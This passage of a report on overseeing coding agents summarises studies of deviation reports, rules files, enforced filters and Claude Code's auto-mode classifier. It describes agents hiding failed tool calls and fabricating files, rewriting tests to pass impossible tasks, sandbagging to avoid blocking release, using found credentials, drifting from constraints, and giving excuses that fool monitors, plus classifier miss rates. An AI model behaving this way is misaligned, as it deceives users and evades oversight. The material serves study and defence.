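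The researchers then added text about 99 facts that the reports had mentioned inadequately. Another bare mention had no detectable effect on the reader's score (a change of −0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1). Adding a passage of evidence from the trajectory instead raised the score by 0.189 compared with the bare mention. The researchers could see the reference answer when they chose the evidence, and some passages nearly repeated it. The gain was 0.138 when the passages closest to the answer were excluded.

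The null result for bare mentions doesn't show that a first mention is useless, because the reports already referred to all 99 facts. The shop's owner would learn something important from "I wrote my own payment code", even with no evidence attached. But the owner couldn't judge from that statement alone whether the library could still be made to work, and the error message in the evidence field would help with that.

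Another experiment tested whether headings help. On 30 separate tasks, the researchers kept the agent's reports and appended a summary in one of several styles. A natural summary described current progress, and a structured one followed a fixed outline. A targeted summary prioritized four kinds of information that reports on earlier tasks tended to lack: failures, facts about the work, progress and the state of the environment. The third column below covers facts that the original reports omitted and that a reader could not infer from them, so the starting score is close to zero.

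| Added to the reports | Length compared with the natural summary | Recovery of facts the reader could not infer | Recovery of all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.017 | 0.512 |
| Natural summary | 1 | 0.031 | 0.518 |
| Targeted summary on the same length budget | 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.564 |
| Structured summary | 2.0 | 0.281 | 0.597 |
| Targeted summary with more room | 3.6 | 0.602 | 0.686 |

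The longest summary also did best, so the rise from 0.017 to 0.602 may reflect length as well as targeting. To separate the two effects, the researchers had a model rewrite whole reports at about their original length, using the full trajectory. The original reports scored 67.2%, natural rewrites 75.5% and targeted rewrites 75.7%, a difference of 0.2 points between the two kinds of rewrite (confidence interval −1.5 to 1.8). When the researchers appended summaries of equal length, targeting kept an advantage of 2.4 points. Choosing the right categories therefore seems to help a little at most. Reports can also improve without getting longer, although the rewriting model only had to write the report, while the agent also had to do the repair.

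This suggests that a deviation report should use its available length for departures. Six full fields for two departures take less time to read than a longer summary of the whole session, and they put the detail where the owner has a decision to make. The evidence field has the best experimental support. It should quote the output and point to the command or changed file, so that the owner can answer the next question without reopening the trajectory. No experiment here tested the fields for reversibility or for the decision needed. The argument for including them is simply that an owner who learns of a departure has to know what can still be done about it.

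It is less certain whether better information leads to better supervision. In a simulation, a model played the supervisor and wrote the agent's next instruction. Giving it a fact missing from the reports changed that instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating a fact it already had. However, the new instructions seldom addressed the added fact explicitly, and the experiment did not show that the code improved.

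### Telling agents to admit failure

The agents in CTXGAP mostly succeeded, so they had nothing to lose by giving an honest account. Guo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which an honest agent has to report that it could not do what the user asked. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in settings such as medicine, law and economics, and broke or withheld the tools that the tasks required. GPT-5 judged whether, in its final answer, each model admitted the failure or disclosed where its information really came from.

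| Obstacle | Concealment | Average over 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | No mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | No mention that information is missing | 76.4% | 55.0% and 90.0% |
| The agent cannot open the file, but a similar file is beside it | Answer from the similar file, without disclosure | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90.0% |
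| The agent has no download tool | No mention of the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% and 97.5% |
| The file does not exist online | No mention that the file is missing | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

The similar-file case is the closest match to the payment example because the agent completed the task with something other than what the user named and did not tell the user. When a download was impossible, some agents went further and saved a fabricated file as if it were the real one. This happened in 22.3% of the tasks without a download tool and in 45.0% of the tasks where the file did not exist. These figures exclude files that contained any hint that they were synthetic.

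GPT-5 never concealed that a file was missing from the internet. Guo and colleagues link this to the training against deception that OpenAI describes in the model's documentation. Yet GPT-5 failed to mention an unreadable file in 62.5% of cases, which matched the average, so whatever it had learned did not carry over to a very similar situation.

The researchers then tried to reduce concealment in three models that did it often by telling them not to guess or simulate results and to report anomalies promptly. On tasks that involved reading files, concealment fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. The paper's abstract calls the reductions limited, but falls of 33 to 48 points are large for a few sentences of instruction. Still, a user who relied on those instructions alone would have received a misleading answer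 in a quarter to a half of these cases.

Two other changes bear on how to design a deviation report. Many of the tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. Removing that requirement lowered concealment by 40, 22.5 and 35 points in the same three models. Agents evidently lean towards a normal-looking answer when the format has no place for "I could not do this", so every item on the approved list should accept that reply. Removing a follow-up task also raised the rate at which agents reported a failed download, by 20, 13.8 and 2.5 points. Agents seem to lose track of an early failure once they have a later task to report on, which is a reason to write each entry when the departure happens rather than at the end.

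These rates apply only to tasks where something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often agents conceal failures in ordinary use. The agents read and downloaded documents rather than writing software, and all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

Coding agents meet a similar obstacle when the tests contradict the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* creates this conflict by altering the tests of existing programming tasks, either changing one expected result or adding a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no code that follows the specification can pass. Because the instructions give the specification priority and forbid changing the tests, the benchmark counts any pass as cheating. Its two task sets cover short, self-contained problems and repairs to large projects from SWE-bench.

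In the large projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks with one altered result and on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered result. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All eight models in the experiment are from 2025 or earlier.

Cheating on this benchmark includes departures that the agent disclosed to the user, so it differs from undisclosed substitution. In one session, Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke the ban on changing tests and said so in its closing summary, which still counted as cheating. The rates are therefore best read as the share of impossible tasks on which the agent departed from its instructions and passed.

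The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often agents cheated on the short problems. The researchers compared four prompts, all of which banned changes to the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass every test. The strictest told it to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if it found a flawed one, and not to write code to fit that test. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%.

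The same approach was much less effective in large projects. Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The reason is uncertain. A contradiction is probably easier to miss among many files than in a single function, but the two sets of tasks also used different harnesses.

Giving agents a way to exit the task worked better for some models. In the standard set-up, the agent had a fixed number of turns and received the test failures after each attempt, but it had no accepted way to finish if it recognized the conflict. The researchers then let the agent submit a set phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the session at once. On contradictory tests in large projects, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

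The strict prompt had already told these agents to stop when they found a flawed test. The new option made stopping an action that the harness supported. A team that wants its agents to stop and ask should therefore build that action into the harness rather than rely on the prompt alone. With the option, the agents did slightly worse on the original, solvable tasks, perhaps because they sometimes gave up on work they could have done. Given the result for Claude Opus 4.1, a team should also test the option on the model it uses.

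Restricting the agent's access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero but also reduced honest success. Making them read-only restored honest performance but prevented only some forms of cheating.

The benchmark also gives grounds for caution about the "reason" field. In one session, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a correct repair, then reversed it after a test failed and said the reversal was for backward compatibility. A model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation, although the new behaviour contradicted the task. *ImpossibleBench* leaves open whether the agent had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. A reviewer can avoid that question by comparing the code with the instruction before reading the reason.

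### Training a model to confess

These remedies all change the agent's instructions or surroundings. Another approach is to change what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a model's score drops when it admits that it broke an instruction, training can teach it to hide the violation.

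OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After the model has given its main answer, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. It lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, with an analysis of whether it followed each one and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only on how complete and accurate it is. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward for its answer.

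A model could try to fool the second scorer too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to pay better. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of tricking the scorer. Tricking the scorer then earns more on average. For the confession, let *d* be the chance that the scorer believes a false denial and *h* the chance that it accepts an honest admission. Honesty earns more whenever

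*h* > *d*

and *h* should be high, because a model that cheated can point to the place where it did so. The argument doesn't need a perfect scorer. It does need a model that knows what it did wrong.

OpenAI tested this idea by deliberately using a weak scorer for both outputs. The task was to write text with an exact number of words in each sentence, and the scorer counted badly. During training, the model learned to make non-compliant answers look compliant. Its confessions also became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. But this was a favourable case, because a wrong word count is easy to admit and verify.

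OpenAI then evaluated a version of GPT-5 Thinking with this training on tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model complied, so it is not the miss rate. If a share *v* of answers broke an instruction, then

share of violations not confessed = 4.4% / *v*

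If half of the answers contained violations, the model would have concealed or overlooked 8.8% of those violations. If a fifth did, the share would be 22%. According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized its mistake. The company tested its own method on its own model at small scale, and describes the work as a proof of concept.

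In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since it rarely reported false violations even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report that it had failed to follow a particular instruction, whereas the untrained model more often expressed uncertainty. A user who asks a model without this training for a deviation report can therefore expect vaguer admissions.

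Results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, which tested whether a model would deliberately do badly to avoid a high score that would prevent its release. In most of the apparent misses, the trained model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly give that motive. An admission may therefore be accurate about what happened but incomplete about why, which is another reason to rely less on the "reason" field than on the others.

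Barak and colleagues note that confessions may also be incomplete, because a model can answer questions honestly without volunteering what nobody thought to ask about. On many of their tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, though many of those tests looked for subtle influences on an answer rather than broken instructions.

### Asking an agent about what it left out

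The 93.6% result in CTXGAP comes from agents accurately describing things their reports had omitted, which seems to answer the objection that an agent can also leave a departure out of its deviation report.

This result answers only part of the objection. The questions came from a model that had read the trajectory, so it could ask directly about the missing fact. A user who has seen only the reports would not know to ask. Most of the questions also concerned ordinary facts about the work, such as what a test script did, and a truthful answer did not expose any misconduct. The result does show that the agent still has the information at the end of a stage. Reports are therefore thin mostly because the agent leaves out information it has, and a form can improve what it chooses to include.

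Concealment that looks deliberate is harder to fix. The three models in the study by Guo and colleagues still hid 25% to 50% of failures after explicit instructions to report them. OpenAI's trained model did much better, but the results are not directly comparable because it had special training, faced different tasks, and confessed afterwards in a separate message. The other models had to balance a general instruction to report failures against the demand for a complete answer. None of these experiments isolates the effect of asking afterwards. Still, doing so takes little effort and fits the evidence from real sessions, where agents usually corrected themselves only when a developer pushed back.

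The age of the models also limits what these experiments can show. Guo and colleagues, *ImpossibleBench* and the original confession experiment all tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may conceal less or differently. Only CTXGAP tested newer models, and it did not study concealment. The problem may well persist, since more than a third of the work reports sampled from real sessions still contained unfaithful claims.

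The approved list helps when the user doesn't know what to ask. Once the work is finished, the harness can ask about each item, such as which library the checkout uses or whether the layout of any table changed, instead of asking "Did you depart from the plan?" This covers only what the owner put on the list. If nobody wrote that the code must not save card numbers in a log file, the harness won't ask about it, and only a review of the diff is likely to catch the problem. A review is also likely to be the only way to catch a mistake that the agent has not noticed, such as charging in pence instead of pounds.

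Requiring an answer to every item is useful even when the agent is not candid. The agent's original work report did not mention the library. With the form, the agent has to write either that it used another solution or "Item 2: followed". If it writes the second, it has made a false claim instead of an omission, and the owner can disprove that claim by searching the diff for the library's name.

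## Experiments comparing written rules with enforced blocks

An agent writes a deviation report only when instructed to, usually by a written rule in a repository file that often also covers style, testing and security. The rule's usefulness depends on how reliably agents follow written rules and on what an enforced block would add.

### A rules file and a filter

The most direct attempt at a comparison is *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), by a single independent researcher. Dhuri gave the same 278-word rules file to four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model), and put a filter in front of some of the actions the file prohibited. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. The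 neutral file helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of extra text. Dhuri turned off permission prompts and archived the hypotheses and analysis code before the run.

In one part of the experiment, the agents extended small web applications in three steps, and hidden tests checked the result. In the other part, every agent except Gemini CLI faced four boundaries: a service that refused its request, a destructive operation, an instruction planted in material it had to read, and advice to install an unnecessary package. Each boundary appeared in five repositories, for a total of 15 single-step runs per boundary under each condition. In these runs, the rules file contained one extra rule about the boundary being tested.

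At the first three boundaries, the agent's requests went to a mock service, a harmless stand-in for a live one. The filter between the agent and the service used no language model. It compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

| Boundary | No file: runs with an attempt | Rules file: runs with an attempt | Neutral file: runs with an attempt | Neutral file: completed crossings |
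|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 1 of 15, blocked | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15, no filter | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive operation | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15, blocked | 3 of 15, no filter | 0 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15, blocked | 1 of 15, blocked | 3 of 15, no filter | 2 of 15 |
| Unnecessary package (never filtered) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

With the filter in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the filter blocked every request. Without the filter, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs with the neutral file, two by Codex CLI and two by OpenCode.

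The 4 of 60 figure counts only completed crossings and includes the package boundary, so it isn't comparable with the 5 of 90. A closer comparison is the 7 of 45 neutral-file runs in which a forbidden request reached the mock service. The service itself refused the request in three of those runs. The neutral-file runs differed in both the filter and the rules, so their higher rate doesn't show that either one discouraged attempts. The filter had also removed the planted instruction from 6 of the 90 steps.

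The experiment lacks its most important comparison, between runs with and without the filter. Dhuri meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both ways, but an error in the run script left the filter on every time. The results therefore don't establish how often agents with the rules file would have crossed a boundary if nothing had stopped them. There were also too few runs to decide any of the four hypotheses about boundaries, since the published plan required at least 20 per condition. The filter's perfect record was predictable because Dhuri built the boundaries and could list every forbidden request in advance, whereas a real team might miss one.

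One secondary result is weak evidence that the written rules changed behaviour. OpenCode used an access credential it had found in the repository in all five runs without a file, and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which banned using credentials the agent had not been given, OpenCode tried once, and the filter blocked the request. Five runs per condition are too few to confirm an effect, especially as this was one of many measures. In three of the nine runs where the credential reached the service, the agent's final message did not mention it.

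The file did not make agents more likely to ask a person for confirmation before the destructive operation. They asked in 11 of 15 runs without the file and 8 of 15 with it. When the service refused a request behind the filter, every agent stopped and reported the refusal, with or without the file. One person made these counts by reading the messages, and did part of the reading after learning the conditions.

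### When two rules clash

The clearest effect of the rules file appeared in the ordinary programming tasks, and Dhuri had not planned for it.

| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Two of the rules were in tension. One was to require an idempotency key for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment. The caller sends this code with a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and avoid charging a card twice. The other rule was to implement exactly what each task asked for and nothing more. The file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement.

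Codex CLI took the strict reading and required a key for operations where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests followed the task and sent no key, so many of them failed. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI announced that the work was finished and that every test passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but its code failed most of the hidden tests. The 11 steps came from four repositories, and each later step inherited the code of the first, so they reflect only four decisions. In the first message for each repository, the agent said that the operation now required a key. It disclosed the addition but didn't say that it went beyond the task, so a reader could easily have taken it for part of the job.

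Codex CLI followed one rule at the expense of another, so the result doesn't show that it is bad at following rules. Dhuri wrote the rules file, the tasks and the tests. Someone else might have written tests that required the added key, and then the other three agents would have lost marks. But the rules file very probably caused the drop. Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file, and it mentioned the added key in its messages in all six repositories where its score fell.

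Each combination of agent, repository and condition ran only once, so it is unknown how often this would happen again. The applications were also tiny, with roughly 60 to 125 lines of code and 5 to 12 hidden tests each, so the way an agent interpreted a single rule could fail half a suite. The experiment also had little chance of showing a benefit to offset the loss. Automated checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across the three conditions, but Dhuri judged all of them to be false alarms, so there were no bugs of those kinds for the file to prevent.

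### How often agents follow a harmless rule

Larger experiments have measured how far agents follow rules when nothing is at stake. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files in a repository help agents finish their work. They built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 tasks from a subset of SWE-bench. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks without a file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file.

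Neither type of file had a statistically significant effect on the share of tasks solved. The share rose by 2.4% on average with developers' files (p = 0.21) and fell slightly with generated ones. Generated files increased the running cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The instructions did change the agents' behavior. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow these files. But average use doesn't measure how often agents comply, and advice about which tool works in a project is easy to accept. Agents may be less likely to follow a prohibition that gets in the way of finishing a task.

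*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured compliance more precisely with a rule too simple to misunderstand. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the same short comment. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, no agent wrote the comment unless the configuration file included the rule. The rule therefore had a clear effect, but in the main conditions that included it, only 60% to 68% of functions had the comment.

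Neither lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines nor moving the rule within it had a detectable effect on compliance. The length result fits poorly with Anthropic's advice that long files reduce adherence, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. Compliance was also about the same with a second file that contradicted the rule (64.1%) as without one (63.7%). This may differ from the Codex CLI result because a comment does not change what a program does and because the two experiments tested different agents.

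The kind of task mattered much more. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing one. It also tended to fall as a session went on. If *p* is the probability that a function complies, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each further function lowered the odds by 5.6% on average:

odds after *k* more functions = starting odds × 0.944^*k*

At that rate, compliance would fall from 70% to about 57% after ten more functions. The decline was uneven and nearly absent in one task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis, so the finding needs replication. Dhuri's test for fading compliance was inconclusive.

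All of this assumes that the agent sees the rule. Open-source communities often put their rules in contribution guides, which no harness loads automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) collected 455 rules on AI-generated contributions, including some that require contributors to disclose the use of AI, from 102 communities. Excluding the file that loads automatically, agents opened the files containing such rules in 3.5% of runs. Compliance was low and uneven.

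### Rules that meet a counter-argument

Other text in a repository may include arguments against a rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a constraint in the file that OpenCode adds to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages. The agent then received 12 programming requests in random order. In some runs, the code contained comments urging it to do the opposite of what the constraint required. The researchers tested three models, with ten runs per condition, and detected violations by matching patterns in the code.

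Each constraint favoured one value over another. One required the agent to save time by relying on a stored login check, while the comments argued for repeating the check before sensitive operations. A model used to detect deliberate violations found none by GPT-5 mini at the start, but by the ninth request GPT-5 mini was breaking the constraint in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Another constraint required the agent to leave personal records unchanged for later analysis. GPT-5 mini followed it without the comments but broke it almost every time with them.

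The drift was mostly towards security and privacy, so a reviewer might well approve of the result. But it still departs from the instructions, and an owner who ordered the faster login check needs to know that the program doesn't have it. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which sometimes left records unprotected despite an explicit privacy rule when comments argued for better data. It said so openly in its messages.

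These numbers are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary project. The codebases were small, and each constraint forced a choice between two options. New comments also arrived as the session went on, so the rise over time can't be attributed to session length alone. Still, an agent that obeys a rule in its first few tasks may break it in the ninth, so a short trial is a weak test of a rules file.

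### The same rules as text and as checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) made the comparison that the script error prevented, though with coding conventions instead of security boundaries. Its tool turns the rules in a repository file into small programs. Some block a forbidden command before it runs, and others inspect the code and return an error that the agent can fix. An agent running GPT-5.2 attempted 300 bug repairs under three conditions: with the rules as text only, with a second model criticizing its work, and with the executable checks. The agent had up to five rounds of correction in the last two conditions.

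| Condition | Tasks that ended with no detected violation | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Text and a critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Text and executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

After the checks, no violations of the rules about commands or project structure remained. The agent also repaired slightly more bugs, so enforcement did not hinder its work here. The comparison favors ContextCov because violations were counted using its own checks. When people reviewed a sample of the problems those checks had flagged in existing code, about one in six was not a real violation. Part of the gain in compliance may come from the agent's extra chances to correct mistakes, although the critic also gave it such chances and compliance fell.

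Many rules have no ready-made block. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public rules files for Claude Code and used a language model to compare their security rules with the product's built-in controls. Two security practitioners checked a sample. Only 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly one defines a match. For example, the built-in controls can block a specific publishing command because the harness can recognize it, but they can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't read the content of a commit. The search found only about two-thirds of the rules in the files, so these percentages may not hold for the rest.

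A team may still be able to enforce a rule that has no built-in control by writing its own check, as ContextCov does. But the developer has to know that a check is needed. Yan points out that the file looks the same whether or not anything enforces the rule, and that the developer gets no signal either way.

### Adding a reporting rule to a rules file

A rule to report deviations would very likely produce more reports than no rule. In McMillan's experiment, one line in a file raised the rate of a behaviour from zero to about two-thirds. The same experiment suggests that a file's length is not much of an obstacle in itself. Conflicts between its rules are a bigger worry. With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so an eleventh rule adds ten pairs. A reporting rule could conflict with one that limits the closing message to a sentence, or with one against interrupting.

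The Codex CLI case also shows how such a rule could fail without any conflict. The agent might have listed no departures from its instructions, because an instruction in the file had called for the key. The rule should therefore ask for anything the agent added that was not part of the task, even where another rule required it. It also helps to state which text takes precedence. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which one added sentence raised the share of choices that followed the existing code, rather than an outdated instruction file, from 4.2% to 91.4%. Agents can interpret the same line differently, so a team should test the wording on the agent it uses, in sessions long enough for compliance to fade.

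An action that the owner cannot accept needs an enforced block, because a written rule is not adequate protection. Even a harmless rule failed about a third of the time in the main conditions, and the agent in the PocketOS deletion also broke written rules. For the reporting rule, the harness can at least keep a session open until a report exists. Repeating the rule at each step might also counter the fading, but Dhuri never ran the condition planned to test that.

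## Tests of approval by people and by classifiers

A team can write an enforced block only for an action that someone anticipated. For other risky actions, a person or a model has to decide whether to allow the command before it runs.

### Prompts, allow-lists and plans

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs across agents and finds that most prompts in working products show the raw command on a single line. Agents usually reserve more informative displays for other decisions, showing diffs for file edits and summaries for plans. A user can read and approve a command that starts a set-up script without knowing what the script will do to the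 project.

An allow-list reduces the number of prompts by letting the user approve a kind of command once, after which the harness runs every matching command without asking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook on running such systems, recommends adding one class of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each. Restarting a service can go on the list, because another restart often reverses the effect. Deleting a branch should need fresh confirmation every time. Hundreds of successful restarts are not evidence that the same agent can replace credentials safely, and a good record applies only to the model and harness version under which it was earned.

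*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarizes Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents. They found that a permission set in advance by a user may be wrong for a later task, even if it made sense at the time. They also found that current systems often make users choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review that they can't inspect.

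With plan approval, the user makes one larger decision. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project, and writes a proposal. It normally cannot make edits until the user approves the proposal. The user can let the agent carry out the plan in auto mode, review each edit by hand, or send the plan back with comments. Because a plan is in ordinary language, it is easier to compare with the original request than a list of commands is.

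However, approving a plan doesn't bind the agent to it. Approval changes the session's permission mode, but the agent can still drop or replace a step. In the payment example, the plan would have said "install the named library and connect it to the checkout", and the owner would have approved it. The installation failed later, so the owner would have missed both departures unless the agent submitted a revised plan for approval.

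### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an action classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the sequence that each proposed action goes through:

1. The harness checks its fixed rules. Tools that can only read or search run at once, as do commands on the user's allow-list. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost anything, since the classifier would otherwise never review the riskiest commands.
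2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Anthropic's reasons are speed and the fact that version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, lets the user review such edits later.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter. A model answers yes or no in a single token (the smallest unit of text it produces), under an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning through the decision before it answers. Only this second check can block the action.
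5. After a block, the harness tells the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get round the restriction.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If the session is running without a user, it ends.

In Anthropic's launch tests, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second check cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The second check can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch anything the filter missed. These rates imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

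The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose, because an agent that has reasoned its way to a bad action could persuade the classifier too, for example by writing that the user had already agreed. *ImpossibleBench* provides some independent support for this worry, since a monitoring model in that study accepted an agent's excuse for reversing a correct repair. The harness also removes tool outputs, which may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file.

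Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it perform worse on a test set of dangerous actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback of this design is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier doesn't receive the list in which the agent found that number. It has to infer from the request alone whether the job belongs to the user. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the environment, such as whether the project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

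In the payment example, auto mode would let the agent write its replacement library without review, because that is an edit inside the project. A command that added the column to the orders table would go to the classifier, which could block it because the owner's ban on schema changes is in a user message. The classifier wouldn't check whether the agent's report of "Done" was accurate.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

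Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans in August 2026. The main evidence it offered was a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside research company hired the testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

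The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that 137 commands were blocked by both and 110 by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
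| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either these reviewers or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the reviewers alone and 0.6 points more than the classifier alone. Adding the reviewers to the classifier would also require a prompt for every action.

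The people were also a worse backup for the classifier than their overall rate suggests. They blocked only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 commands that it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognize.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to prompts after seeing many of them. It is weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the others in more than fatigue.

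The testers probably did worse than developers would at work, because they had no project of their own to lose and knew little about the system they were supposedly protecting. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is watching. It's unclear how far these effects cancel out, but their net effect would have to be very large to close a 75-point gap.

A larger problem is that Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so a classifier could catch them while knowing little about the project. Many harmful commands look ordinary and do damage only because of the database they reach. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study, and published the results in the announcement that promoted the new default. Anthropic also says there that business customers who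 adopted auto mode merge about 25% more pull requests. None of this makes the counts wrong, but an outside group would need the list of commands to repeat the study.

### Approval in everyday use

According to the same announcement, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the number alone can't show that, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. The 97% figure does show that an approval rate is a poor test of whether an action is safe to put on an allow-list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a practitioner's suggestion to extend permission once users approve about 95% of a class of actions without changes, and notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. Claude Code's overall approval rate is already above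 it.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of single actions, which suggests that people do engage with a proposal they can read. But they may reject a plan because it is too complicated or uses the wrong approach, and almost every plan can be improved, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous plans. It is still encouraging for undisclosed substitution, since a user who objects to an approach is comparing the proposal with the request, which a single command rarely allows.

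Many users avoid permission prompts, so the alternative to a classifier is often no check at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and most of those rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any command and another 43% that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

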